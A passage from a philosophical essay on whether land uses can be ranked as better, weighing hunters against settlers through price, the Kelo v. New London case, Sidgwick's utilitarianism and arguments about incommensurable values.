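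In Scitovsky's case the test favours replacing whichever arrangement is in place, while in the valley it favours keeping it. The valley can't produce his reversal if neither group would pay more for the land than it would accept for it. For both moves to pass, the settlers' offer would have to exceed the hunters' asking price, and the hunters' offer would have to exceed the settlers' asking price. Since the hunters' asking price is at least as high as their offer, the settlers' offer would then exceed their own asking price, which contradicts the assumption. Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. This prevents contradictions but doesn't help in the valley, where both moves fail. Neither use counts as an improvement on the other, so whoever has title keeps the land.

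### How large the gap is

Willingness to accept is usually well above willingness to pay, as it is in the valley. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that, on average, people asked about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. In 2014, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt analysed 338 estimates from 76 studies and found a ratio of about 3.3, using a kind of average that is less affected by extreme results. Horowitz and McConnell also found that the gap was larger for goods less like those people ordinarily buy. It was smallest in experiments with money or tokens for it, and largest for things that have no market, such as clean air or a stretch of wild land.

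A ratio of 20 to 1 is far above these averages, but most of the studies are about things much less important to people than the place they live. Economic theory also gives a reason to expect big gaps in such cases. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be very large when a good has no close substitute, because the owner could not use the money to replace it.

Some economists think that experiments exaggerate the gap. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported that it disappeared for coffee mugs once they had trained people in how the pricing procedure worked and given them paid practice. That is a reasonable doubt about mugs, but practice wouldn't remove the hunters' difficulty, which comes largely from having little money and no other valley. Price is close to neutral when the thing at stake is a small part of everyone's wealth and something similar is for sale nearby.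 This is why Mises's argument works as well as it does for steel and timber. These conditions hold for most of what a farmer buys and sells, but not when a people's land is taken.

### Whether defenders can settle the title first

The simplest reply is that some other principle, rather than price, decides who should first own land, and prices then guide the owners. Carden, for instance, defends the first user's right to appropriate land as private property. But if the hunters were the first users of the valley, it belongs to them under this principle, unless hunting doesn't count as use. The settlers could then offer to buy it, and if the hunters declined, the settlers would lose the argument that theirs was the better use.

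Law can also change the price by limiting who may buy. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire Indian land, by purchase or just war. Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that this rule kept prices low because it stopped Europeans from bidding against one another. Settlers also depleted the game and spread disease, which weakened the Indians' bargaining position. Defenders of the United States' record emphasize that it paid for most of the land it took from them. On Kades's account, though, the low prices are better evidence of the legal limit on buyers than of the land's worth to the sellers.

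Posner wanted his standard to settle the first assignment of rights, with each right going to whoever would value it most, which in practice means whoever would win an auction. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, asked why anyone should want that result. Suppose Derek is poor and sick, and a certain book is one of his few comforts, but he would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it on the chance that he may read it someday. If an official takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, society's wealth goes up by a dollar. Dworkin thinks the extra dollar of wealth is no gain at all, not even one too small to justify the harm to Derek, since nothing about the new situation is better merely because the book has gone to someone who would pay more for it.

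This objection does not depend on the valley example. Derek's and Amartya's prices give one clear answer about who should have the book, but Dworkin argues that the answer doesn't matter. Posner replied in *The Value of Wealth* (1980) that where people can bargain easily, the law should make them bargain, so under his theory an official would not normally take Derek's book. That reply deals with the official but doesn't explain why the extra dollar was worth having. Posner also argued that people would consent in advance to rules that maximise wealth because they could expect to gain on average, much as the buyer of a lottery ticket accepts the risk of losing. This argument has some force for citizens who share in the gains over a lifetime, but very little for hunters whom the rule removes from their valley at the outset.

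Dworkin allowed that someone might value wealth for what it leads to. A society with more of it can usually feed and house people better, and a judge who aims at wealth may do more good than one who aims at happiness directly. But someone who defends price on those grounds is treating it as a guide to some other end, not as neutral between ends, and has to say what that end is.

### Kelo v. New London

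These arguments have been tested in American law through eminent domain, the power of federal, state and local governments to force owners to sell land for "public use" if they pay just compensation. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Connecticut city wanted to use this power to take houses in Fort Trumbull, a neighbourhood on a peninsula in the Thames River. A naval research centre that had employed over 1,500 people there closed in 1996, and two years later the city's unemployment rate was nearly double the state's. When the drug company Pfizer announced that it would build a $300 million research facility next to Fort Trumbull, a private non-profit corporation drew up a plan for 90 acres of the area, with a waterfront hotel, shops, about 80 new homes, offices, marinas and a riverside walk. The city expected the plan to create more than 1,000 jobs and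 raise tax revenue.

Most owners in the area sold, but nine refused. They owned 15 properties, which covered 1.54 of the 90 acres, according to their lawyers, Bullock and Berliner, in *Arguing Kelo Then and Now* (2025). Susette Kelo had lived in her house since 1997 and prized its view of the water. Wilhelmina Dery had lived in hers since her birth in 1918. Nobody claimed that the houses were in poor condition.

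The Court ruled for the city by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "public use" had long meant public purpose, which included economic development. The owners had asked for a rule requiring reasonable certainty that the promised benefits would arrive, but the majority refused because it did not think federal courts should second-guess a city's judgment about its own plan. *Locke's Theory of Just Expropriation and Kelo v. City of New London*, by the economist John Quiggin (2015), describes this as exactly Locke's reasoning, in which land should go to those who will make the best use of it. The city's case does resemble Locke's reasoning, but the Court's resembles it less, because the majority found only that the city was entitled to think offices and a hotel would be a better use than the houses. When the owners asked what would stop a city from giving A's land to B merely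 because B would use it more productively and pay more tax, Stevens said that such a transfer would look suspicious, but that the Court did not have to decide that question yet.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought the Court had in effect decided the question. She wrote in dissent that if predicted benefits to the public are enough, nothing prevents a state from replacing any Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton or any farm with a factory, and nobody can be sure that she already makes the most productive use of her own property. Bullock and Berliner recall that the city's lawyer had agreed at the hearing that the motel could be replaced. According to the political theorist Jacob Levy, who commented on Quiggin's post, James Madison had made much the same objection to taking Indian land for farming. Madison said that, by the same argument, any owner could lose land to a more efficient farmer.

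Both sides in *Kelo* could appeal to price. Nobody had offered the owners enough to make them leave, so by their asking prices the houses should have stayed. But just compensation normally means market value, so eminent domain replaces the price the owner would accept with the price a typical buyer would pay. In the valley, the settlers would get the land for about 5 million, though the hunters would not give it up for less than 20 million. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a separate dissent that no compensation is possible for the "subjective value" of land taken this way to the people who lose it.

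A good argument for ignoring owners' asking prices is that someone who holds the last plot a project needs can demand far more than the plot is worth to them. If several owners do this, a project that would benefit everyone may fail. Stevens noted that the problem might be especially bad in small, old cities, where centuries of building have divided the land into many plots, though he also cited the view that developers can avoid it by negotiating in secret. Outsiders cannot easily tell a strategic refusal from a sincere one, but O'Connor wrote that these owners objected on principle and were not holding out for more money. If she was right, their refusal was evidence of how much they valued their homes, which market value did not reflect.

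The city did give weight to attachment to a place in one case. The Italian Dramatic Club, a private men's club founded by immigrants from the Marche region, stood on land marked for demolition. Bullock and Berliner describe a meeting in June 2000 at which the club's representatives, including a former justice of the state's supreme court, told the planners that the club was part of the area's cultural heritage. The club kept its building, but the planners made no such exception for the Derys, whose family had been in their house for over a century. As lawyers in the dispute, Bullock and Berliner are hardly impartial, but O'Connor's dissent also records that the plan kept the club and called for demolishing the homes of three owners in the same parcel. It is hard to think of one set of weights that would give this result if applied to both the club and the homes.

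The promised development did not happen. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving, and much of the cleared land stood empty for about two decades. The Day's *New London approves Fort Trumbull apartment, garage projects* reports that the city sold 6.28 acres to a developer for $500,001, or about $80,000 an acre. The developer planned 500 apartments and a 1,200-car garage, and expected to start building in early 2025, according to the Renaissance City Development Association's *RCDA Projects*. The council approved nearly $6.5 million in tax breaks for the project over 20 years, about thirteen times the land's sale price, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Kelo's pink house survives in another part of the city, where its new owners moved it, but its original lot was still empty in June 2025, Reason reported.

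These facts count against the city's forecast more than against its standard. A plan can promise the right things and fail to deliver them, and the hotel and offices might have succeeded in a better decade. But the failure does show that the city, like Locke with his thousand acres in America, compared an existing use with one that its supporters had only estimated, and the estimate came from people who wanted the land. By Bullock and Berliner's count, forty-seven states changed their laws after the ruling, though *20 Years Later* (Keller, 2025) reported that the precedent still stood in December 2025.

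One large project has opened on the site, a recreation centre that cost about $42 million. The city dedicated it in June 2025, on part of the plan area next to land the city had taken from its owners. At the ceremony, the mayor said people would go there for community, friendship, wellbeing and health, according to CT Examiner's *New London Opens Rec Center to a Burst of Emotion* (2025). When the centre was still a proposal, a critic named Mitchell told The Day that it would take up land that could be producing taxes.

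## The view that welfare is the standard behind the others

A defender of New London's recreation centre could answer Mitchell that taxes are worth collecting only because they pay for things that improve people's lives, and that the centre does this directly. Similarly, there is no point in growing more calories if the extra grain will rot, and money matters for what it buys. On this view, all the usual measures are stand-ins for welfare, which means how well lives go for the people living them. The better use of land is the one that produces more welfare, counting everyone's equally.

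Ranking uses by welfare gives sensible results in two cases where ranking by price gave poor ones. Dworkin's Derek gets more out of his book than the rich man who would outbid him, so he should keep it. In the hunters' valley, the efficient use depended on who owned the land. But a settler's relief from hunger or a hunter's pleasure in the place is much the same whoever owns it, so a ranking by welfare need not change when ownership does.

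### The point of view of the universe

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic argument for counting everyone equally in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He first argues that a smaller good now is not preferable to a larger one later merely because it comes sooner, since both are parts of the same life. He then treats each person's good as part of the good of all sentient beings. One individual's good matters no more than another's, he writes, "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. He adds that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, and infers that each of us should give anyone else's good as much weight as our own.

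Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended this principle in a 2014 book named after Sidgwick's phrase. Their most disputed argument, which they restate in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016), is about evolution. They argue that natural selection would lead people to care about themselves, their relatives and those who might return a favour, but not about strangers with whom they will never cooperate. So the belief that strangers matter equally is less likely to be a by-product of what helped our ancestors survive, and more likely to be something people grasp by reasoning.

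Roger Crisp objects that evolution would not produce pure egoists either, since it favours people who make sacrifices for their kin. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that looking after oneself usually helps to pass on one's genes, while helping strangers at a cost to oneself seldom does. They call their argument persuasive but not decisive. That seems fair, because a belief can lack an evolutionary explanation and still be false. If the argument works, it counts against settlers who give extra weight to their own people's welfare.

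This view doesn't define welfare. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that the principle of benevolence leaves open what has value in itself. They point out that if only the free action of moral agents had value, the principle would require concern only for moral agents.

Sidgwick therefore argues separately that happiness is the only ultimate good. He thinks that when people reflect calmly, they can justify the importance they give to knowledge, beauty or freedom only by the happiness these lead to. He also thinks common sense praises such things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce, though he admits that several cultivated people disagree. He argues that people need a standard covering both happiness and these other goods to decide how far to pursue truth or freedom when doing so causes pain, and he challenges his opponents to offer a better one than happiness. He had found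 no other systematic answer that deserved serious consideration.

This is a good challenge to settlers who say that farming is better all things considered but can't explain how they weighed those things. But the need for a common standard is weak evidence that happiness is the right one. People also need a common unit to trade timber against steel, and that doesn't mean timber and steel exist for the sake of money.

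### Sidgwick on hunting grounds

In the *Methods*, Sidgwick also asks whether a right to freedom could settle who may keep others off land. He finds it paradoxical that a hunter could exclude sheep from all the ground his expeditions might cover. But if the hunter may not do this, it is unclear how freedom alone could entitle the shepherd to exclude someone who wants to till the soil, or a person using the surface to exclude a miner.

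Sidgwick gives his own answer in *The Elements of Politics* (1891), where he takes the total happiness of everyone concerned, "civilised and uncivilised", as the ultimate end. He did not think this protected hunting, and he writes that the moral right of "savages" to their hunting grounds cannot override "the claim of civilised races to expand". He compares the hunters to a farmer who has no right to stop a railway from crossing his land.

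Sidgwick did set conditions. He held that settlers owed full compensation for any definite property they took, and adequate compensation for lost hunting and fishing even where the inhabitants did not claim to own the land. He thought transfers should be voluntary as far as possible, partly because forced ones cause violent resentment. He suggested that the government might at first be the only lawful buyer, so that settlers could not exploit the sellers' ignorance. In Kades's account of *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, a rule of that kind kept prices low, which is a reason to doubt that it would have protected the sellers.

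In these passages Sidgwick never estimates how happy the hunters were, or how much happiness they would lose. The railway is also a poor comparison, because a farmer who gives up a strip of ground goes on farming, whereas hunters who lose their hunting grounds have to find another way to live. At the invented prices from the valley, compensation that the hunters themselves regarded as full would cost 20 million, four times what the settlers would pay for the land. Sidgwick asks only that the hunters be compensated as fully as possible and given whatever share of the advantages of civilisation they could receive. The dispute was partly about whether those were advantages to the hunters.

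He was gentler with European states. He thought a state with large stretches of cultivable waste could not justify shutting out all orderly, self-supporting immigrants, but he wanted a compromise that would let it select and limit them, a power he did not offer the hunters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) concludes that Sidgwick did not rise above the imperialist and racist tendencies of his time. A utilitarian can reasonably reply that he misapplied a sound principle, since utilitarianism gives a hunter's happiness the same weight as a settler's. But Sidgwick could state the result without adding up people's happiness, and there was no agreed method of doing so that would have shown he was wrong.

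### Pleasure, desire and a list of goods

Counting welfare first requires a theory of what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists say it is having certain things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, that make a life better whatever the person's attitude to them.

Suppose a young woman grew up at a trading post between the hunters and the farmers and could join either group. The table gives invented scores for her life with each. Because it covers only one person, nobody has to compare her welfare with anyone else's.

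| Theory and measure | Hunting | Farming |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure: pleasant hours minus unpleasant hours in a typical day | 7 | 4 |
| Desire: how many of the ten things she most wants she would get | 4 | 7 |
| Objective list: security plus autonomy, each out of ten | 4 + 9 = 13 | 8 + 5 = 13 |

She would enjoy her days more with the hunters, but she wants a stone house and a field to leave to her children. The hedonist ranks hunting higher, and the desire theorist ranks farming higher. On the list, the two lives tie until somebody decides how much each item counts. If security counts double, farming wins by 21 to 17, and if autonomy counts double, hunting wins by 22 to 18. The three rankings would differ even if all the scores were accurate.

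A desire theorist might say that only well-informed desires count, and that she would want to hunt if she knew how pleasant hunting was. Perhaps she would, but she might know this and still prefer the house. The hedonist would then think she was choosing the worse life for herself, the desire theorist would deny it, and further facts about the valley wouldn't settle who was right.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer settle on pleasure as the measure of welfare. According to Schultz, in a review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, they reject every form of desire theory and find life satisfaction too fickle to be the measure. They dismiss objective lists partly because hedonism can be seen as a list with one item. That seems to count against their argument, since it means the hedonist has also had to decide what belongs on the list. Singer had defended a desire theory in earlier work. He was an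 impartial utilitarian both before and after he changed his mind, so impartiality can't explain the change.

People who agree on a theory of welfare may still disagree about whether to maximise the total or the average. Suppose the valley can support either 100 hunters whose lives each score 8 or 1,000 farmers whose lives each score 2. Hunting gives the higher average, but farming gives the higher total, 2,000 against 800. Schultz credits Sidgwick with noticing that the two measures can favour different choices. Sidgwick preferred the total, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer cautiously side with him, though they admit that this could favour a vast population whose lives were barely worth living. Locke's ten-to-one ratio is a powerful argument for farming if the total matters, but it may not support farming at all if the average does.

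### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Anyone who says that farming yields more welfare overall also has to weigh the settlers' gains against the hunters' losses. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, had doubts about such sums. In a passage that Binmore (2009) quotes in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he says one might as well add twenty apples to twenty pears.

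In 1938 the economist Lionel Robbins retold a story about an official in India explaining Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that the principles could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins did not sympathise with this claim, but could not see how anyone could refute it with evidence. He favoured treating people as equally capable of satisfaction, but considered this an ethical assumption, not a scientific finding. Most economists came to share his view that other minds are inscrutable, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which argues against that view.

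The Brahmin's claim is a better-use argument. Sidgwick's principle allows that one person may get more good out of something than another, so a settler could claim that his people deserve the valley because they have finer feelings. Some writers now make a similar claim for digital minds.

Observing what people choose doesn't let us compare their welfare. Suppose a hunter is indifferent between moving to the next valley and tossing a coin to decide whether he stays or moves to a city. If staying scores 10 for him and the city scores 0, the next valley scores 5. But scores of 1,000, 0 and 500 would fit his choices equally well. The same is true of a settler's choices, so we can't tell from their choices whose units are larger. *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) holds that the question cannot even be discussed within the standard theory of personal preference, because nothing in that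 theory depends on comparing people.

One possible solution is to score each person's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0. This is easy to apply and treats people alike. However, it gives a settler's mild disappointment the same weight as a hunter's heartbreak, and the comparison was meant to measure that difference.

John Harsanyi proposed in 1955 that an impartial judge should imagine being each person in turn, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The judge would ask whether it is worse to be a hunter who loves the valley as hunters do and has lost it, or a settler whom the hunters have turned away. People do something like this whenever they decide which of two friends needs help more. Harsanyi thought that judges who knew enough psychology would agree. But they might still disagree if one cares more about freedom and another about safety, and then the outcome depends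 on who is judging.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has defended a third method, which counts the smallest difference in happiness that a person can notice as one unit, whoever the person is. This at least defines a unit, but someone who notices finer differences has more units between misery and bliss, and so counts for more, as the Brahmin thought he should.

Robbins's doubt goes too far if it means that nobody can ever compare two people's welfare. A starving child is worse off than a landowner whose view is spoiled, and the evidence from their bodies and behaviour is about as good as the evidence that other people have minds. Binmore shares the view that rational ethics would have little content if such comparisons made no sense. Comparisons of welfare are therefore reliable enough to act on when one use of the valley would leave people starving, but they are much less reliable when both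 peoples are adequately fed and one side's comfort must be weighed against the other's attachment to the place.

### Wanting the life one grew up in

Even a perfect measure of satisfied desire would have another problem, because people's desires depend partly on how they grew up. Children of hunters learn to want open country, the company of a hunting party and a place near their ancestors' graves, while children of farmers learn to want a full barn and land in their own name. If each group counts how many of its desires each way of life would satisfy, hunting may score higher for the hunters and farming for the farmers.

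Adding up satisfied desires across both groups does favour one use of the land, but not for a very good reason. The larger group will tend to win, and the settlers can become the larger group by bringing in more settlers. They could also change the hunters' desires. Sidgwick wanted colonial governments to give the inhabitants the instruction they needed to share "the life of civilised mankind", and hoped the colonising people would completely absorb them. If that worked, the hunters' grandchildren would want farms and the count would favour farming, just as it could have favoured hunting if the hunters had brought up the settlers' children.

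Some philosophers would discount desires that people have adapted to their circumstances. Jon Elster's example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. This is sensible when people have stopped wanting things because they had no hope of getting them. But a settler who says the hunters have resigned themselves to having no barns assumes that barns are worth wanting. The hunters could say that the farmers have resigned themselves to long days of dull work. Deciding which desires come from resignation requires a view of what is good for people apart from what they want.

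John Stuart Mill proposed judging which of two pleasures is better by asking people who had experienced both. In a letter of 1753, Benjamin Franklin described people who had lived among both Indians and colonists. He wrote that Indian children brought up by colonists would visit their relations and refuse to come back, while colonists captured young by Indians and later ransomed by their friends soon tired of English life and escaped to the woods. The captives may only have wanted the life they had grown used to, but that doesn't explain the Indian children's choice. Franklin was generalising loosely and gave no figures, so this is only slight evidence that the hunters' life was better, but it does suggest that Locke should not have assumed which life was better.

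### Armstrong and Miller on who should have resources

The political theorist Chris Armstrong judges claims to natural resources by welfare, but reaches very different conclusions from Sidgwick's. In *A Reply to My Critics*, Armstrong (2021) puts everyone's basic rights first. Beyond that, he thinks people should share the benefits of resources in whatever way best promotes equal access to wellbeing. The shares needn't be equal, since people differ in how well they can turn resources into wellbeing, and those who are badly off may need more than an equal share to catch up.

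Armstrong also thinks that attachment to a resource can support a special claim to it, and he leans towards an objective list partly because it helps to sort deep attachments from shallow ones. His example of a shallow one is a man who would be sorry to see a fish called the sarcastic fringehead die out, but only because he likes making jokes about its name. A desire theorist might have to count this as an attachment, whereas someone with a list can say that it serves nothing important in the man's life. Armstrong distinguishes a hunter, who is attached to his prey, from Norwegians who value the public services that oil pays for, since money from anywhere would pay for those services equally well. In the valley, this distinction favours the hunters over settlers who want the land only for the income from wheat.

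But in his theory, attachment doesn't entitle anyone to better access to wellbeing than other people have. Armstrong (2015) argues that neither being attached to resources nor having improved them justifies a nation's permanent sovereignty over them.

In *Armstrong on justice, well-being and natural resources* (2021), David Miller says this approach neglects production. He thinks Armstrong treats resources mainly as things to consume, and to a lesser extent as things to enjoy, although people also turn them into something of greater value to others. Labourers on the Isle of Portland, for example, quarried the stone for St Paul's Cathedral, which millions of other people have enjoyed. Miller thinks control of such resources should often go to whoever will make the best use of them. He cites Aristotle, who would give the best flutes to the best players, and suggests that the reason is the benefit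 to the audience. Miller says a seam of coal or ten acres of farmland would add nothing to his own welfare because he couldn't use them. If the aim were equal access to welfare, it would be simpler to pay everyone a regular income and leave the coal to people who can mine it.

This is a serious objection to handing out resources one by one to equalise welfare, but a weaker objection to welfare as the measure of better use. The flautist's audience and admirers of St Paul's benefit, and a follower of Sidgwick would count those benefits and might well agree about the flutes. Miller and Armstrong disagree mostly about distribution. If settlers turn land into welfare more efficiently than hunters, someone who wants the largest total has a reason to give the settlers more land, while someone who wants equal access to wellbeing may have a reason to give the hunters more. Locke thought that Americans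 lived much worse than the English, and on Armstrong's principle that would count in favour of the Americans' claim.

Miller also does not offer his principle as a way to choose between peoples. He accepts that hunter-gatherers can have a claim to land because they use it sustainably, even if they don't improve it. He says no culturally neutral standard exists for comparing the worth of different nations' resources, because a place may have spiritual or historic significance that its market price leaves out. The flute example does not help with the valley, because hunters and settlers disagree about what the land is for.

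### What the welfare view has to defend

Parts of the welfare view favour neither hunters nor settlers. Both can accept that hunger, disease and the early death of children count against a use of land. Once they agree on what welfare is, whose welfare counts and how to add it up or distribute it, it is a factual question which use does better. Counting a hunter and a settler equally also favours neither of them in advance, but it is still an ethical claim, which egoists and people who think they owe more to their own nation reject.

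The choices between pleasure, desire and a list, and between the total, the average and equality, all need an ethical defence, because each can change which use ranks highest. The assumption that only welfare matters also needs one. Sidgwick thought it would be irrational to aim at beauty in nature that nobody could ever contemplate. G. E. Moore quotes him in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, and responds by imagining two worlds that no one will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, though he later doubted this.

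The hunters may similarly think that it would be wrong to plough up their ancestors' graves even if no living person ever found out. Someone who ranks uses by welfare can count the distress that ploughing would cause the hunters, but their objection is about what they owe to the dead.

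## The view that ways of life cannot be ranked

The hunters' duty to their dead is part of a way of life that also includes the hunt and the open country, while the settlers' pride in a well-kept farm is part of another. Value pluralists hold that there are many ultimate goods and that no single life or society can have them all. If so, hunting and farming might each be good in its own way, without either being better overall.

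The philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin did much to make this view familiar. Berlin (1969) writes in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that where people agree about ends, the only questions left are about means, and those are technical rather than political. If settlers agree that the valley is for growing food, an agronomist can tell them whether to plant wheat or barley, but not whether growing food matters more than leaving the graves alone. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the modern debate about comparing values to Berlin's essay, which he first gave as a lecture in 1958.

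Berlin came to pluralism partly through the history of ideas. According to Reason's *Conflict of Visions*, he found in Machiavelli two sets of ultimate values and no principled way to choose between them, although Machiavelli found the choice easy. He then found in the eighteenth-century writers Vico and Herder the idea that each culture has its own vision, which may overlap with others but differs in central ways. First Things' *The One and the Many* takes Berlin to mean that no criterion can decide among such visions, so people must simply choose. That makes him sound like a relativist, which he denied being. He argued in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) that people can use their imagination to understand what a distant culture values, and that the first public duty is to avoid extreme suffering. A pluralist of this kind can still say that a use of land that starves people is bad in any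 culture.

Having many ultimate goods doesn't by itself prevent ranking. Someone can value both company and quiet for their own sake and still know that a week with old friends would be better than a slightly quieter week alone.

Elizabeth Anderson gives one reason why some things might have no ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. She thinks a comparison of two things' overall value is true or false only if it serves some practical purpose. Ranking all the world's art from best to worst would be pointless and boring, so on her view there is no truth about the ranking. She also thinks people often decide without comparing values at all. Someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what she owes her mother and her friend, much as the hunters ask what they owe their dead. Chang replies that people do sometimes need the comparisons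 Anderson thinks pointless. The valley may be such a case, although the need to rank hunting against farming arose only when other people wanted the hunters' land.

### Raz's two careers

Joseph Raz, whose pluralism allows for many good but incompatible ways to live, proposed a test in 1986 for when a ranking fails. Neither of two options is better than the other, and a third option is, or could be, better than one of them without being better than the other. This test is the basis of the small improvement argument, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out in general form. Here it is with Raz's lawyer and clarinettist, compared by how good each career is as a career, and with a pay rise from one of Chang's examples:

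1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, which contradicts steps 2 and 3.
5. So the original legal career is neither better than the musical career, nor worse, nor equally good.

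Weights don't behave like this. If two sacks weigh exactly the same, one more grain in either makes it the heavier.

To apply the argument to the valley, suppose that herders live there instead of hunters. Herding gives people open country, work with animals and seasonal moves between pastures, while farming gives them a full barn and a permanent house. Someone who knows both lives might judge that neither is better. Now suppose that each farming household harvests one more sack of wheat a year. This makes farming slightly better, but it would be strange to conclude that farming is now better than herding. If it isn't, the two lives were not equally good to begin with.

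The argument depends on the first step, which Locke would have rejected. A more cautious critic might say that one life is better but nobody can tell which. Chang answers with the case of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. She would judge a more fragrant cup of the same tea better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. She can hardly be missing a fact about which drink tastes better to her, but nobody has that sort of authority over which way of life is better.

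Chang's other example is closer. A hiring committee reads everything that two philosophers have written, debates it at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang says this process has given the members positive evidence that neither is better, so they aren't merely uncertain. This is a reasonable answer for people who have studied both options carefully. But few settlers have herded and few herders have farmed, so most of them are in no position to assert or deny the first step.

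Chang also gives a version of the argument that needs no judgment about any particular pair. It compares a modest herding life with a series of farming lives that differ only in the size of the harvest, from starvation to great plenty. The starving farmer's life is worse than the herder's, and the richest farmer's is better. If a single sack of wheat can't turn a farming life from worse than herding into better than herding, at least one farming life in the series must be neither worse nor better. That life can't be exactly as good either, because half a sack more would then make it better than herding and half a sack less would make it worse. Those two lives would be only one sack apart, which contradicts the assumption that a single sack can't make that difference.

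This version works only if the two ends of the line are easy to rank. Chang calls these comparisons "nominal-notable" because they set a poor example of one kind against a superb example of another. The argument therefore shows at most that between the clear cases there is a middle range in which neither life is better and the two are not equal. It can't show that ways of life can never be ranked. A settler who says farming would be the better life in this valley has to show that it lies above that middle range.

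### Incomparable, vague or on a par

Philosophers disagree about what is true in the middle range. Raz holds that the two lives are incomparable. As Constantinescu (2011) explains in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, this means it is false that either life is better than the other and false that they are equally good. On this reading, the settler who says that farming is better has said something false, and so has a herder who says that herding is better.

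If ways of life cannot be ranked, the better-use argument loses a premise, but this doesn't entitle the herders to stay. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. If the second, weaker condition is enough, a government could replace herding with farming without making a mistake, since farming is not worse. It could also leave the herders alone. The herders would need some other reason to object, such as that they already live there.

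John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, describes a puzzle for anyone who thinks either choice is permissible when two options cannot be ranked. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in occupied France who could either stay with his mother or try to join the Free French in Britain. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe passage to stay, and the next day accepts a more dangerous one. If staying is incomparable with both passages, neither choice was wrong. Yet he has ended up with the dangerous passage when he could have had the safer one. A government could do the same to the valley by replacing herding on good pasture with farming, and later replacing farming with herding on whatever pasture remained after ploughing.

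Broome thinks the middle range is a matter of vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with a series of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are redder than the orange and the bluish purples are not, but for some colours in between it is unclear, because "redder" has no exact boundary. People could draw the boundary in many acceptable places. On the theory of vagueness Broome uses, a claim is definitely true only if it is true for every acceptable boundary.

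He can therefore say that one of the student's two choices was wrong, though there may be no answer to which. The safe passage is better than the dangerous one, so wherever someone draws the boundary of "better", either the safe passage is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous passage. By the same reasoning, at least one of the government's two conversions of the valley was a mistake.

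That is an advantage of Broome's view, but believers in incomparability can reply that succeeding in a career takes continued commitment, so the reasons for choosing one also count against switching back and forth. The same is true of a way of life, and more so when a whole people has to learn it.

Broome used to argue, more ambitiously, that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument relied on his "collapsing principle": if A is definitely not better than B, but B is not definitely not better than A, then B is definitely better than A. Luke Elson found a counterexample in his own taste in holidays. He prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and size makes no other difference to him. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not the better destination, but France is not definitely not better. The principle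 therefore implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large.

Broome now accepts that the principle isn't always true, though he still thinks it may hold in common cases. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without using the principle. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that Broome's argument rules out the other view, and describes a model that allows both.

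If Broome is right, the claim that farming is the better life is neither true nor false in the middle range. A settler who makes it relies on one acceptable boundary when others would give a different answer. To say that farming is definitely better, he would have to show that it is better on every acceptable boundary, which is close to showing dominance. Broome also thinks that permission comes in degrees. As harvests rise, choosing farming becomes more nearly permissible, even before farming is definitely better. An extra sack of wheat within the range therefore strengthens the settler's case a little, whereas Raz would say it changes nothing.

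Chang agrees with Raz that neither life is better and that they are not equally good, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that a slight change in one respect could make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. If it can't, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. In the same way, the herding life is comparable with the starving farmer's life, and should remain comparable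 as the harvest grows one sack at a time.

Chang's argument resembles the old argument that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains someone removes. She admits that the two have the same form, but denies that hers depends on vagueness in the same way. Several philosophers have questioned whether her argument is sound, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

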